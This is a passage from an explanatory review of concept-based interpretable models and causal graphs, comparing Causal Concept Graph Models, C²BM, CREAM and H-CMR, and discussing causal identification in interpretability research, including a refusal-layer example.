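3. The model predicts every variable a second time, using the blended vectors of the other variables but never its own. A k × k table of weights, the adjacency matrix, sets how much each variable counts in predicting each other one.
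4. Training removes weights below a threshold and penalises loops, which leaves a sparse graph with arrows in one direction.
5. After training, the model unfolds this graph. It predicts the variables that have no incoming arrows from the image, then the variables that depend on them, and so on to the end.

Without the duplicate layer in steps 2 and 3, lipstick could depend on makeup while makeup depended on lipstick, and the model could compute neither first. With two copies of each variable, every arrow runs from the first layer to the second, so training can cover all possible arrows. Dominici and colleagues prove that the unfolded graph gives the same conditional probabilities, assuming the two copies of each variable have the same value.

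The adjacency matrix starts from the labels. The starting weight for a pair of variables is a conditional entropy,

H(vᵢ | vⱼ) = −Σ p(vᵢ, vⱼ) log p(vᵢ | vⱼ),

which measures how much uncertainty about vᵢ remains for someone who knows vⱼ. Dominici and colleagues chose it because it can differ between the two directions. But the difference, H(vᵢ | vⱼ) − H(vⱼ | vᵢ), always equals H(vᵢ) − H(vⱼ). It therefore depends only on how evenly each variable splits between present and absent. How common lipstick is in a set of photographs is no evidence about whether lipstick causes anything.

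The penalty on loops is Tr((I + (β/k)·A∘A)ᵏ) − k, where A is the weight matrix with small weights removed, A∘A squares each weight, I is the identity matrix and β is a scaling constant. Raising the bracketed matrix to the power k adds up all routes through the graph of up to k steps, and the trace, Tr, keeps those that return to where they started. Subtracting k removes the routes that never left, so the penalty is zero only if the graph has no loops. For two variables with arrows of weight a and b in opposite directions, and β = 1, the penalty is a²b²/2. Deleting either arrow brings it to zero, so the penalty alone does not determine which one to delete.

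The training objective adds this penalty to the errors in the first guesses and second predictions. While learning to make the second predictions, the model receives the true values of the other variables instead of its own guesses, which prepares it for values that a person will later set by hand. In most experiments, another term rewarded the model for changing its predictions more when someone flipped a variable.

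A user can do four things with the finished graph:

| Operation | What the user does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Replaces a wrong prediction with the true value | The model recomputes everything downstream, including other concepts |
| Do-intervention | Sets a variable to any chosen value and cuts its incoming arrows | Downstream variables respond and upstream ones do not |
| Counterfactual | Keeps the vectors from a particular image, changes a variable and reruns the model | The model returns the predictions it would have made for that image |
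| Blocking | Fixes all the children of a variable, then changes the variable | Variables further downstream stay the same |

Pearl's method for counterfactuals starts by inferring the background factors from what actually happened. In a Causal CGM, those factors are the vectors the network has already computed from the image. For a single photograph, the counterfactual is therefore the same calculation as the do-intervention.

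### Which results come from the design

Dominici and colleagues tested two versions of the model. One learned its graph during training. The other used a fixed graph, which they had obtained beforehand by running a causal discovery algorithm on the labels. The four datasets were Checkmark, a small artificial table of numbers; dSprites, drawings of simple shapes; CelebA, photographs of celebrities; and CIFAR-10, small pictures of animals and vehicles. The results table shows the percentage of labels, for concepts and answers together, that each model predicted correctly.

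| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 90.2 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 94.9 |
| CBM | 90.3 | 99.6 | 79.0 | 92.2 |
| Causal CGM, graph from discovery algorithm | 89.4 | 99.4 | 78.4 | not run |
| Causal CGM, learned graph | 88.2 | 99.4 | 78.2 | 93.3 |

These accuracies are empirical results that the architecture does not guarantee. With the learned graph, accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points lower than the black box's, and on CIFAR-10 it was higher than the ordinary CBM's.

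To test corrections, Dominici and colleagues distorted the inputs so that the models made more mistakes. They then corrected concepts one group at a time and measured accuracy on the variables they had not corrected. On CelebA, that accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points after seven corrections. The CBM and the concept embedding model gained a similar amount only when the team corrected every concept.

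Part of this advantage comes from the design. Correcting a concept in a Causal CGM can change other concepts, but in a CBM it can change only the answer, so the CBM's remaining concepts could not have improved on any dataset. The design does not ensure that the recomputed values are better, but the 15-point gain is evidence that they were on CelebA. The benefit was smaller on Checkmark, which has only four variables. On CIFAR-10, the CBM did better once every concept had been corrected, partly because the distorted inputs had produced unusual vectors in the Causal CGM. The team also corrected the models in different orders, starting with the variables that had the most descendants for the Causal CGM and with the worst-predicted concepts for the others.

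The blocking result follows almost entirely from how the models are designed. Dominici and colleagues picked a variable and one of its children, fixed the child, flipped the parent and measured how much the final label still changed. In the Causal CGM, 0% of the original effect remained on every dataset, while in the CBM about 98% remained on CelebA. Once every path from the parent to the label passes through a fixed variable, the parent cannot affect the label, and Dominici and colleagues themselves describe this as "by design". The CBM's figure is just as predictable, because each concept has its own arrow to the answer and fixing one does little to the effect of another.

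The percentages also don't show how large the effect was before blocking. On CelebA, it averaged only 0.04 in the Causal CGM with the learned graph, compared with 5.58 on the same scale in the CBM. The dSprites result is more impressive because the effect fell from 34 to zero.

The builder can also influence the size of these effects by adding a training term that rewards them. On dSprites, adding the term raised the average effect of flipping a variable from 6.9 to 17.5, while accuracy barely changed. On CelebA, however, the average for the learned graph fell slightly, from 2.9 to 2.2. A large effect in the model can therefore reflect a training choice as well as a strong pattern in the data.

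A more serious limit is that blocking cuts off a named variable but not the image. The vectors that travel along the remaining arrows still come from the whole picture. In another experiment, on artificial data, Dominici and colleagues left out 90% of the relevant concepts. The CBM became less accurate, but the Causal CGM stayed at about 85%, which they credit to its vectors. Information from the missing concepts must have reached the answer some other way. This helps accuracy but makes it harder to remove a bias, because signs of gender in a photograph could still affect the answer after a user has blocked the gender variable.

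### What if I would wear lipstick?

In one published counterfactual, the model had labelled a smiling person in a CelebA photograph as not attractive and as wearing neither lipstick nor heavy makeup. Dominici and colleagues asked, "What if I would wear lipstick?", and set the lipstick variable to "present". The labels for "attractive" and "heavy makeup" both changed to "present". When they added a separate makeup variable, "big lips" changed too.

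This account correctly describes what the model does, but it is false of people, because putting on lipstick does not cause someone to put on other makeup. The model has learned that celebrities who wear lipstick usually wear other makeup too. The answer is useful for checking the model for bias because it exposes that pattern, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to wear lipstick.

The example is also a small test of whether users can predict the model's behaviour. Dominici and colleagues extracted logical rules from both CelebA graphs, and the model's answer partly fits the rules for the graph from the discovery algorithm. In those rules, lipstick makes a face attractive, and lipstick on an attractive face implies heavy makeup. But the rules also imply that the person should have gained wavy hair and an oval face, and neither label changed. The rules leave out the image vectors, which,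 as Dominici and colleagues caution, can alter the prediction for an individual photograph. Users may therefore have to run the model to learn what it will predict, because working through the rules by hand can give the wrong answer.

### What a user can infer from an arrow

A Causal CGM could use a graph other than the one it learns from labels. In the learned CelebA graph, the arrow between lipstick and attractiveness runs the other way, from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick", so setting lipstick to "present" in that graph would leave "attractive" unchanged. The two versions differ by only 0.2 percentage points in accuracy, but only the other version lets a change to lipstick affect "attractive".

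The dSprites data are a clearer example because Dominici and colleagues wrote the true rules themselves. Hearts on the right are large, hearts at the top are red, and the answer is positive for shapes that are both large and red. The discovery algorithm recovered all of these rules. The learned graph had the correct rule for the answer, but it predicted shape from size, and colour from shape alone. The model was 99.4% accurate with either graph. On the simpler Checkmark data, both methods found the correct graph.

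Dominici and colleagues accept that retraining on the same data can produce a different graph. They do not consider this an objection, because many decision procedures can work for the same task and there is no single correct one. A user can inspect several trained models and choose the fairest. It is reasonable for a description of one model to apply only to that model, but a company that retrains its model then has to inspect it again, even if the data and the accuracy are the same.

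Within a given model, the absence of a path is more informative than its presence. If no path leads from "smiling" to the answer, a user can tell from the graph alone that changing the smiling variable cannot change the answer. If there is a path, an effect is possible, but the user has to run the model to find out how large it is. The average of 0.04 on CelebA shows that the effect can be small. In either case, the user cannot infer from the graph what would happen to a person.

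Edges in other concept graphs support different inferences. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses edges to represent the learned "relational strength" between concepts, and its model passes information along them before predicting the answer. An edge in this graph means that the model uses two concepts together, not that one causes the other.

*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) fits a graph to an existing language model. The method takes the model's 64 most often active concepts and looks for a loop-free set of weighted arrows that predicts each concept's activity from the others. These arrows summarise correlations among activations, so they could misrepresent even the model. To test them, the method switches off 20 concepts with many outgoing arrows and compares the effects with those of switching off 20 random concepts. It treats a ratio of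 1 as chance. A Causal CGM computes its predictions by following its arrows, so it does not need this test to show that they describe the model.

### Definitions of interpretability that leave out the world's causes

Several recent definitions of interpretability are in line with Dominici and colleagues' view. Physics usually aims to learn how nature works, yet *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand a model's inner workings and how it reaches its predictions. The definition also covers practical matters, such as whether people can query the model and see its code, but not whether the model's workings match nature's.

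*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal test of whether a model is interpretable to a particular user. Suppose a model decides whether the digit in a picture is even. The user can run the model and translate its output into words, or she can translate its inputs into words, such as "not a one" and "not red", and work out the answer herself. The model is interpretable to her if the two methods agree for every possible input, and partly interpretable if they agree for only some.

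Nobody could compare the user and the model on every possible image. Even a 10 × 10 picture of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. If the answer depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 cases to compare. Concepts therefore make the comparison short enough to carry out, and this role in the definition has nothing to do with causes.

The definition still needs some connection to the world, because the concepts have to mean what the user thinks they mean. In one example from *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a model swaps the Latin words for "zero" and "one". Its answers are still correct, and both routes agree as long as the translation swaps the words back. The data alone may not reveal such a swap, so someone has to supply labels or examples that establish the meanings.

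*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers and others, treats a user's ability to predict the model's output as "essential (but not enough)". It adds that the model should keep only the information the task needs, that its concepts should keep their human meanings, and that its calculations should have a form the user can reason about. Suppose a model gives a positive answer when exactly one of two concepts is present. A student who can only add up weighted concepts could not reproduce its answers, but a researcher who can reason with more complicated functions could. The model is interpretable only to the researcher, although the world is the same for both.

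In this framework, corrections, do-interventions and counterfactuals all use the same kind of calculation inside the model, and none requires a claim about what would happen outside it.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, reduce the conditions to three: the user and the model agree on what each concept means, the output depends only on those shared concepts, and the model combines them in ways the user can follow. They compare existing methods and mark the ordinary CBM as meeting the last two conditions by design, and the Causal CGM as meeting neither. Barbiero was also a joint first author on the Causal CGM paper, so this is partly a self-assessment. The rating is consistent with the experiment with missing concepts, in which the Causal CGM stayed accurate by using information from outside its named variables.

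Requiring the output to depend only on shared concepts can make a model less accurate. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories with 623 concepts. A model restricted to the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one, so it was far worse at predicting the next word. Adding an unrestricted side channel closed most of the gap, but the average effect of changing a concept fell to about a third of its size in the restricted model. They then trained the concept part separately, so the side channel could not influence what it learned. This version had the lowest perplexity of their concept-based models and about twice the concept effect of the one with the unrestricted channel. Users can also switch off its side channel to see what the concepts predict on their own.

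The rule that predicts smoking from lung cancer, and heart attack from smoking, can meet all three conditions. It is short, it uses only named concepts, and a user and a model can easily agree on who counts as a smoker. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues object in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that existing concept-based models miss the true causal mechanisms behind their data, so a definition that accepts this rule is too weak for them.

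## The view that concept structure should follow real causal mechanisms

A CBM for lung cancer might list both "smoker" and "cough" as grounds for its prediction. De Felice and colleagues worry that a reader would conclude that treating the cough lowers the risk of cancer. An ordinary CBM makes this mistake easy because it connects every concept directly to the prediction, whether the concept is a cause of the disease, like smoking, or an effect of it, like the cough. De Felice and colleagues want the concepts to follow a graph of real causes and effects, and the model to compute its predictions along that graph.

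### Causal reliability

Termine and Primiero (2024), in *Causality Problems in Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish three problems that the technical literature treats as one: causal opacity, causal interpretability and causal reliability. De Felice and colleagues adopt the term "causal reliability". A model is causally reliable with respect to a phenomenon if and only if the structure of its decision-making is consistent with the causal mechanisms behind that phenomenon.

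A model can be transparent without being reliable. Suppose a model sorts pictures of coloured digits into odd and even using two concepts, number and colour, with an arrow from each to the answer. A user can see how the model reaches its answer, but a digit's colour has nothing to do with whether it is even. Dominici and colleagues would agree. But their paper and the one by De Felice and colleagues, which share Barbiero as an author, differ on whether transparency is enough. De Felice and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell causes from accidental correlations will do badly when conditions change, and will mislead anyone who uses it to decide what to do.

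The definition covers only structure, meaning which variables feed into which. A model could have all of these connections right and still get the size, or even the sign, of an effect wrong.

### How a Causally Reliable CBM works

De Felice and colleagues build their model, the Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Model (C²BM), in four steps:

1. If the data have no concepts, a language model (GPT-4o) proposes some. A filter removes names that are too long, too similar to one another or to the answer, or absent from the images. A model trained to match medical images with text then labels each image. Only one of the nine datasets, a set of chest X-rays, needed this step.
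2. An algorithm called Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) looks for a graph that fits the labels. It starts with no edges and keeps adding the edge that most improves a score of fit. When no addition helps, it removes edges for as long as that improves the score. The result is a Markov equivalence class, so some edges have no direction.
3. For each undirected edge, a program retrieves passages from the web and from scientific abstracts. A language model reads the best five and picks one of three options: changing the first concept changes the second, changing the second changes the first, or neither. It answers ten times and the most common answer wins. "Neither" deletes the edge.
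4. A neural network learns to predict the variables along the finished graph.

In the fourth step, an encoder turns the input into one vector uᵢ for each variable. The model predicts variables with no incoming arrows directly from their vectors. Every other variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes,

Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ Vⱼ, with the weights θᵢ = rᵢ(uᵢ).

Here rᵢ is a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs the weights of the equation. In Asia, a small textbook network about lung disease, the score for shortness of breath is θ₁ × bronchitis + θ₂ × "tuberculosis or lung cancer", which the model converts to a probability. The user sees a simple sum for any one patient, but the weights can differ between patients, which lets the model represent more complicated relationships across them.

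The model also drops every concept that is not a direct or indirect cause of the answer. This removes the cough, and therefore the misreading, from a lung cancer model, but it also removes evidence. In the earlier swelling example, a C²BM that predicted the disease would have no swelling concept for the doctor to correct. A full causal model can be used to infer the disease from the symptom with Bayes' rule, but a C²BM computes only from cause to effect. The published tests on textbook networks avoid this problem because the predicted variables, such as shortness of breath and blood pressure, have no effects in the network.

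### Accuracy and distance from the true graph

Five of the datasets come from textbook networks in the public bnlearn collection. Each network has a known graph and known probabilities, which De Felice and colleagues used to draw 10,000 cases. These cases have no images, so the team made each input by compressing the true concept values and mixing them with an equal share of random noise. They removed most of the concepts in the two reduced versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

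| Data | Opaque network | Flat CBM (linear) | C²BM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 71.0 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Insurance | 66.8 | 67.1 | 66.4 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 62.8 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Hailfinder (hail forecasts) | 72.0 | 72.2 | 74.1 |
| Coloured digits | 91.2 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 75.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Birds (invented survival score) | 60.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
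| Chest X-rays | 80.0 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| Asia, reduced | 71.0 | 56.0 | 70.8 |
| Alarm, reduced | 62.8 | 52.7 | 60.5 |

The C²BM's accuracy ranges from 2.3 percentage points below the opaque network's to 2.9 points above it, so forcing predictions through a causal graph reduces accuracy little, if at all, here.

The team compared the graphs with the true ones by counting wrong edges and computing a version of the structural Hamming distance, which adds up penalties for the differences between two graphs.

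| Network | True edges | Wrong edges: flat CBM | Wrong edges: GES alone | Wrong edges: GES and language model | Distance: flat CBM | Distance: final graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Sachs | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 | 11.75 | 1.8 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 | 36.5 | 6.3 |
| Alarm | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 | 69 | 11 |

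The size of the fall from 45 to 5 on Alarm depends heavily on the penalties. An arrow that shouldn't exist adds 1 to the score, a reversed arrow a third and a missing one a quarter. De Felice and colleagues chose these values because they consider a false arrow riskier than a missing one. The flat CBM draws 36 arrows into blood pressure, of which 34 are false, and it misses 44 true ones, so it scores 34 + 44/4 = 45. A graph with no edges would score 11.5 on Alarm and 16.5 on Hailfinder, so the learned graph's 11 on Hailfinder is only a modest improvement over an empty graph.

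The count of wrong edges is easier to interpret. On Hailfinder, the learned graph has 22 mistakes, compared with 66 edges in the true graph. That is far better than the flat CBM, but a user who wants to act on a particular edge can't tell whether that edge is correct. The graphs also need plenty of data. With 100 cases instead of 10,000, the mistakes rose to 31 on Alarm and 56 on Hailfinder.

Most of the improvement came from GES. The language model fixed three edges on Alarm, one on Insurance and none on Hailfinder, partly because it is given only the edges that GES left undirected. It made a large difference only on Sachs, where it fixed ten edges with the help of local documents, including the paper that the network comes from. Without documents, 12 mistakes remained on Sachs instead of 7. In a separate comparison, a newer language model, GPT-5, reduced the average on Sachs from 8.5 to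 3 but made little difference elsewhere.

### Corrections, coloured digits and hiring

De Felice and colleagues next replaced predicted concepts with true values, starting at the top of the graph and working down. Average accuracy on the remaining variables rose more in the C²BM than in the other models, and with fewer corrections. As with Causal Concept Graph Models, part of this advantage follows from the design. Correcting a single concept improved the final answer about equally in all the models, but the C²BM gained more accuracy on the concepts between the corrected one and the answer.

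In the coloured-digit test, every odd digit in the training images was green and every even digit was red or blue, and the test images reversed this pattern. GES linked colour to whether a digit was odd or even because the two were correlated in the training data, but the language model deleted the link.

All the models still failed on the reversed images, because the network that reads the image had learned the colour shortcut. The graph made a difference only after someone supplied the true digit. The C²BM then reached about 90% accuracy, the largest improvement of any model. But the digit alone determines whether it is even, so a model that used only the digit would be right every time. The remaining errors most likely come from the weights, which the hypernetwork still sets from the coloured image.

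The fairness test used photographs from CelebA and a fictional hiring manager who favours attractive applicants. The team defined applicants as "qualified" if they were attractive or wore both lipstick and heavy makeup, and as "should be hired" if they were qualified and had a pointy nose, which the role required. The team then fixed "qualified" and measured how much changing "attractive" still affected the hiring decision. The effect was 0.0% in the C²BM. In the flat linear CBM, it was 12.3% before the team fixed "qualified" and 21.9% after.

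As in the blocking test on Causal Concept Graph Models, the result is zero by design, because the only path from "attractive" to the decision runs through "qualified". The photograph can still influence the decision, here through the weights.

### Information that goes around the graph

De Felice and colleagues prove that a C²BM is a universal approximator whatever its graph, meaning that it can match any input-output pattern that an ordinary neural network can. This is possible because the hypernetwork computes the weights from the input, so it can learn to produce whichever weight is needed. Suppose the correct score for a patient's shortness of breath is 1.8, and bronchitis is its only direct cause in the graph. If the bronchitis score is 0.9, a weight of 2 gives the right result. If the graph wrongly has an unrelated concept with a score of 0.1 as the cause instead, a weight of 18 gives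 the same result.

They checked this by reversing, deleting or adding edges in the graphs. When the damage equalled 100% of the graph, accuracy was at most 1.6 points lower than with 5% damage, and on Insurance it was the same. They present this as robustness to mistakes in the graph. It also means that good accuracy is not evidence that the graph is right.

In the reduced Asia data, "smoker" was the only concept left for predicting shortness of breath. The flat CBM scored 56.0% and the C²BM 70.8%, so nearly 15 percentage points came from parts of the input that no concept covers. De Felice and colleagues count this as an advantage, since real concept sets are rarely complete. But a user who reads "smoker → shortness of breath" off the graph would miss most of what the model uses.

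Varying weights can also produce odd mechanisms. In one published explanation from the Asia dataset, the model gave a patient a 99% probability of lung cancer, yet predicted no shortness of breath. It had put a strong negative weight on the arrow from "tuberculosis or lung cancer" to shortness of breath. The arrow is correct, but in the network that generated the data, these diseases make shortness of breath more likely.

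De Felice and colleagues say they do not claim to identify the true structural functions. Their model approximates outcomes "as if" the unknown equations had produced them, and they hold that this approximation, together with the graph, is enough to compute reliable interventions. That is doubtful, because the C²BM computes its substitutes for an SCM's background variables from the same input that shows the concepts. If an X-ray shows signs of bronchitis, those signs can enter the vector that sets the weights for shortness of breath, and those weights don't change when a doctor sets bronchitis to "absent". During training, the team sometimes replaces predicted concepts with true ones, which teaches the model to use the concepts but doesn't remove information about them from the vectors.

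The textbook networks come with all their probabilities, so De Felice and colleagues could have calculated the true effect of each do-intervention and compared it directly with the effect the C²BM predicts. They compare graphs and accuracies, but not these effects.

Their method also assumes that the concept list includes every common cause. If the list has "yellow fingers" and "lung cancer" but not "smoker", GES will link the first two. The language model might correctly delete that link, but only if GES has left it undirected. For future work, they propose partial ancestral graphs, which can mark a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause. They concede that biased data or documents can make the graph less reliable.

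### How well language models orient causal edges

The training data of the language model in step 3 may have included descriptions of Asia and Alarm, in which case a test on these networks measures memory. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues gave models such as GPT-4 a network's name and list of variables and asked for the edges (*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, 2025). They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed edges that are correct) and recall (the share of true edges found) and equals 1 when both are perfect. F1 was 1.00 on Asia and 0.49 on Alarm, which is still high for a network with 666 pairs of variables.

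Memory probably contributed little to the C²BM's results, however. On Alarm, the language model could improve on GES by only three edges. When De Felice and colleagues had it judge every pair on Alarm without GES or retrieved documents, it got 543 of the 666 wrong. Evidently, a model can recite parts of a famous graph and still answer poorly when asked about one pair at a time.

Two recent papers describe the likely reason. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports that language models can recognise that two variables are causally related but still be wrong about whether the link is direct or which way it runs. In a graph with few edges, these mistakes produce many false edges. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) finds the same pattern of high recall and lower precision on several bnlearn networks, and warns that these networks are probably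 in the models' training data.

Language models do much better when they only have to choose the direction of an edge. Across 26 benchmark networks, *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that a language model oriented 96% of the detected true edges correctly, against 77% for a method that used data alone. The data were more useful for finding the edges. This supports De Felice and colleagues' division of work, although their language model can also delete edges, and language models are worse at judging whether an edge exists.

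The best evidence from less famous networks comes from Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*. They asked a small model, GPT-5 nano, the two kinds of question separately, and also asked it to recite each network.

| Network | Correct direction | Correct on whether a causal link exists | Result when asked to recite the network |
|---|---|---|---|
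| Asia | 100% | 68.4% | Almost perfect |
| Sports (football results) | 100% | 91.7% | 2 of 15 edges |
| Property (investment) | 83.9% | 43.9% | No edges |
| Alarm | 82.8% | 52.2% | Empty list |
| SimSUM (respiratory disease) | 100% | 76.0% | Few matching variables |

The model could recite only Asia, yet it also gave the right direction every time on Sports and SimSUM, so general knowledge seems to be enough to orient many edges. The averages somewhat overstate the model's ability, though. Tench and Demeester left out one network because its variable names had no meaning, and another because many of its arrows ran from evidence to cause (from violence to age, for instance). For Alarm, they added hints to the prompt, including one that measurements can't cause the bodily states they measure. Some of the answers marked wrong about whether a link exists are debatable. For example, a kinked breathing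 tube could plausibly contribute to a pulmonary shunt, but the Alarm graph has no causal path between them.

Real research problems are harder because they mix familiar variables with new ones. Srivastava and colleagues tested language models on four graphs from studies published after the models' training cut-off. On a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables, the better of two language-model methods scored 0.56, compared with 0.93 on Asia. Using that method's answers to guide PC, a data-based algorithm, raised the score to as much as 0.73. On a graph of COVID-19 complications with 63 variables and 138 edges, no method scored above 0.07. These were older language models, and GPT-5's result on Sachs suggests that newer ones would do better where the difficulty is missing knowledge.

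The "true" graph is also less certain in such cases. Five experts drew the Alzheimer's graph separately and disagreed substantially, so the published version includes the edges that at least two of them drew.

### Graphs that experts supply

De Felice and colleagues note that human experts can supply a C²BM's graph in place of the pipeline. Other teams have designed models around human knowledge without requiring it to be causal.

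*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents CREAM, a model whose designer specifies in a graph which concepts may influence which others and which may influence each answer. The network sets all other connections to zero. For pictures of clothing, the graph runs from "clothes" to "tops" and from there to "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt". These arrows describe categories, since being a top doesn't cause a garment to be a T-shirt. The graph can also include two-way links between correlated concepts, such as the colours of different parts of a bird, and groups in which only one concept can be true. Kalampalikis and colleagues say they use causality only as "a guiding analogy".

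The CREAM paper also criticises C²BM for not accounting for how much of its prediction comes from outside the concepts. CREAM puts that extra information in a separate side channel. Training discourages the model from relying on this channel, and the paper proposes a way to measure how much it contributes. A designer can also leave the channel out.

In *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) propose an intermediate approach, a model called H-CMR. It learns a graph from the labels, along with a set of logical rules for each concept, such as "C₃ is true if C₀ is true and C₁ is false". For each input, a neural network selects a rule, and the model applies it to the parent concepts. People can edit the graph and the rules during training, which helps when data are scarce. Debot and colleagues stress that H-CMR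 does not try to learn the causal dependencies in the data.

In H-CMR, the network that selects a concept's rule can bypass the graph. If a concept has the two rules "true if C₀ is true" and "true if C₀ is false", one rule gives "true" and the other gives "false" whatever the value of C₀. The network can then determine the concept's value by choosing between them.

| Model | Where the graph comes from | Do the arrows stand for real causes? | How unnamed information reaches the answer |
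|---|---|---|---|
| C²BM | Data and a language model, or experts | Intended to | Through weights set from the input |
| Causal Concept Graph Model | Learned in training, or a discovery algorithm | Not required | Through vectors computed from the image |
| CREAM | Experts, or automatic discovery | Not required | Through an optional, restricted side channel |
| H-CMR | Learned, with optional human edits | Not required | Through the choice of rule |

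In both CREAM and H-CMR, correcting one concept can update the concepts that depend on it. A doctor or birdwatcher who corrects a model can therefore get this benefit from a graph of categories or correlations. But only a graph that has the causes right would show a patient that suppressing a cough won't prevent cancer.

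## The view that claims about a model's internals need causal identification

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers can't ignore causal inference, even if they only want to know how a model behaves. A researcher who says that a language model uses the concept of honesty is making a causal claim, because she means that the model's output would change if something inside it changed.

Such claims are easy to test in one respect. A researcher who has a network's weights can set any activation, meaning any of the numbers its layers produce, to any value and run the network again. She can therefore measure the effect on the model directly, whereas a doctor cannot rerun a patient's illness without the drug. It is harder for her to know which concept she has changed. Each layer of a large network produces thousands of activations, and none is labelled with a concept such as honesty. She has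 to decide which combination of them counts as the concept, and several incompatible choices may fit everything she has measured.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state three things along with any claim about a network's internals:

- the estimand, such as how much the chance of a certain answer changes when a concept's representation changes;
- the intervention class, meaning the kinds of change to the network that would measure it;
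- the equivalence class, meaning all the explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, illustrate the equivalence class. Looking at the filings or weighing them does not reveal which one is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet does.

The main example is refusal. Language models refuse some harmful requests, and a "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets around the refusal. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain layer, with activations h, is responsible for refusing. She can ask this at each of Pearl's three levels.

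**Association.** She labels prompts by whether the model refused and trains a probe to predict the label from h. If the probe works, P(refuse | h) differs from P(refuse), so refusal is decodable from this layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might, for instance, detect violent words and affect both h and the refusal by separate routes.

To intervene, she replaces h with a fixed value h̃, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares P(refuse | do(h = h̃)) with the normal refusal rate. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal on the prompts she tested. It does not show that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for new jailbreaks.

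To answer a **counterfactual** question, she takes one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded and looks for a change to h that would have made the model refuse. A correct answer applies only to that run. To extend it to other prompts, she needs a structural model of how the parts of the network depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong if it means the experiment can't be run, since most networks can process the same prompt again with an edited activation. It is more convincing as a point about interpreting the result, because rerunning the prompt shows how the edit changed the output but not whether it changed only one concept.

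They find similar gaps between claim and evidence in most of the standard methods for studying networks:

| Method | A common conclusion | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model computes with this concept | A simple classifier can read the concept from the activations |
| Sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a long list of features with few active at once | The features are the model's own unique set of concepts | The features reconstruct the activations well |
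| Automatic descriptions of features | The feature stands for the concept in its description | The description predicts which texts activate the feature |
| Circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of components behind a behaviour | This circuit is the mechanism | Disabling the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |
| Steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations | The model has an internal variable for this concept | Adding the direction shifts the model's behaviour |

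To see how common the problem is, they classified 186 claims from 50 papers. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the method could justify. They judged each claim's strength largely by its verb, so "encodes" could count as a counterfactual claim. The figure therefore partly reflects loose vocabulary. They attribute the problem to the field's young terminology, not to unreliable findings.

### Questions with one answer and questions with several

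In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because nobody had corrected for running so many tests at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks produces similar false discoveries. Better statistics would remove some of them, but others would remain because the question has no unique answer, however much data the researcher collects.

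| Question about a network | Does it have one answer? |
|---|---|
| How well does it perform on a given set of tasks? | Yes, once the tasks and the measure of success are fixed |
| How much of an effect on the output passes through a given component? | Yes, because the researcher can specify the intervention exactly |
| Is that component where the behaviour happens? | No, because other components may be sufficient on their own |
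| Which circuit produces the behaviour? | Often no, for the same reason |
| Which concepts lie behind the activations? | Not without additional information |

The paper illustrates the circuit problem with a very small network. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a candidate circuit, researchers often set everything outside it to zero and check that the output stays the same. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the correct answer, which includes both units, and leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

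Setting either unit to 1 rules out the circuit with only the other unit. With A at 1, for example, the output is 1 whatever the input is, but the circuit with only B predicts that the output will still equal X. Setting a unit to 0 rules out the circuit with only that unit. With A at 0, the network still outputs X, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. As long as at least one candidate correctly predicts the result of every intervention, adding interventions can shrink the set of surviving explanations but never enlarge it. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would separate the candidates.

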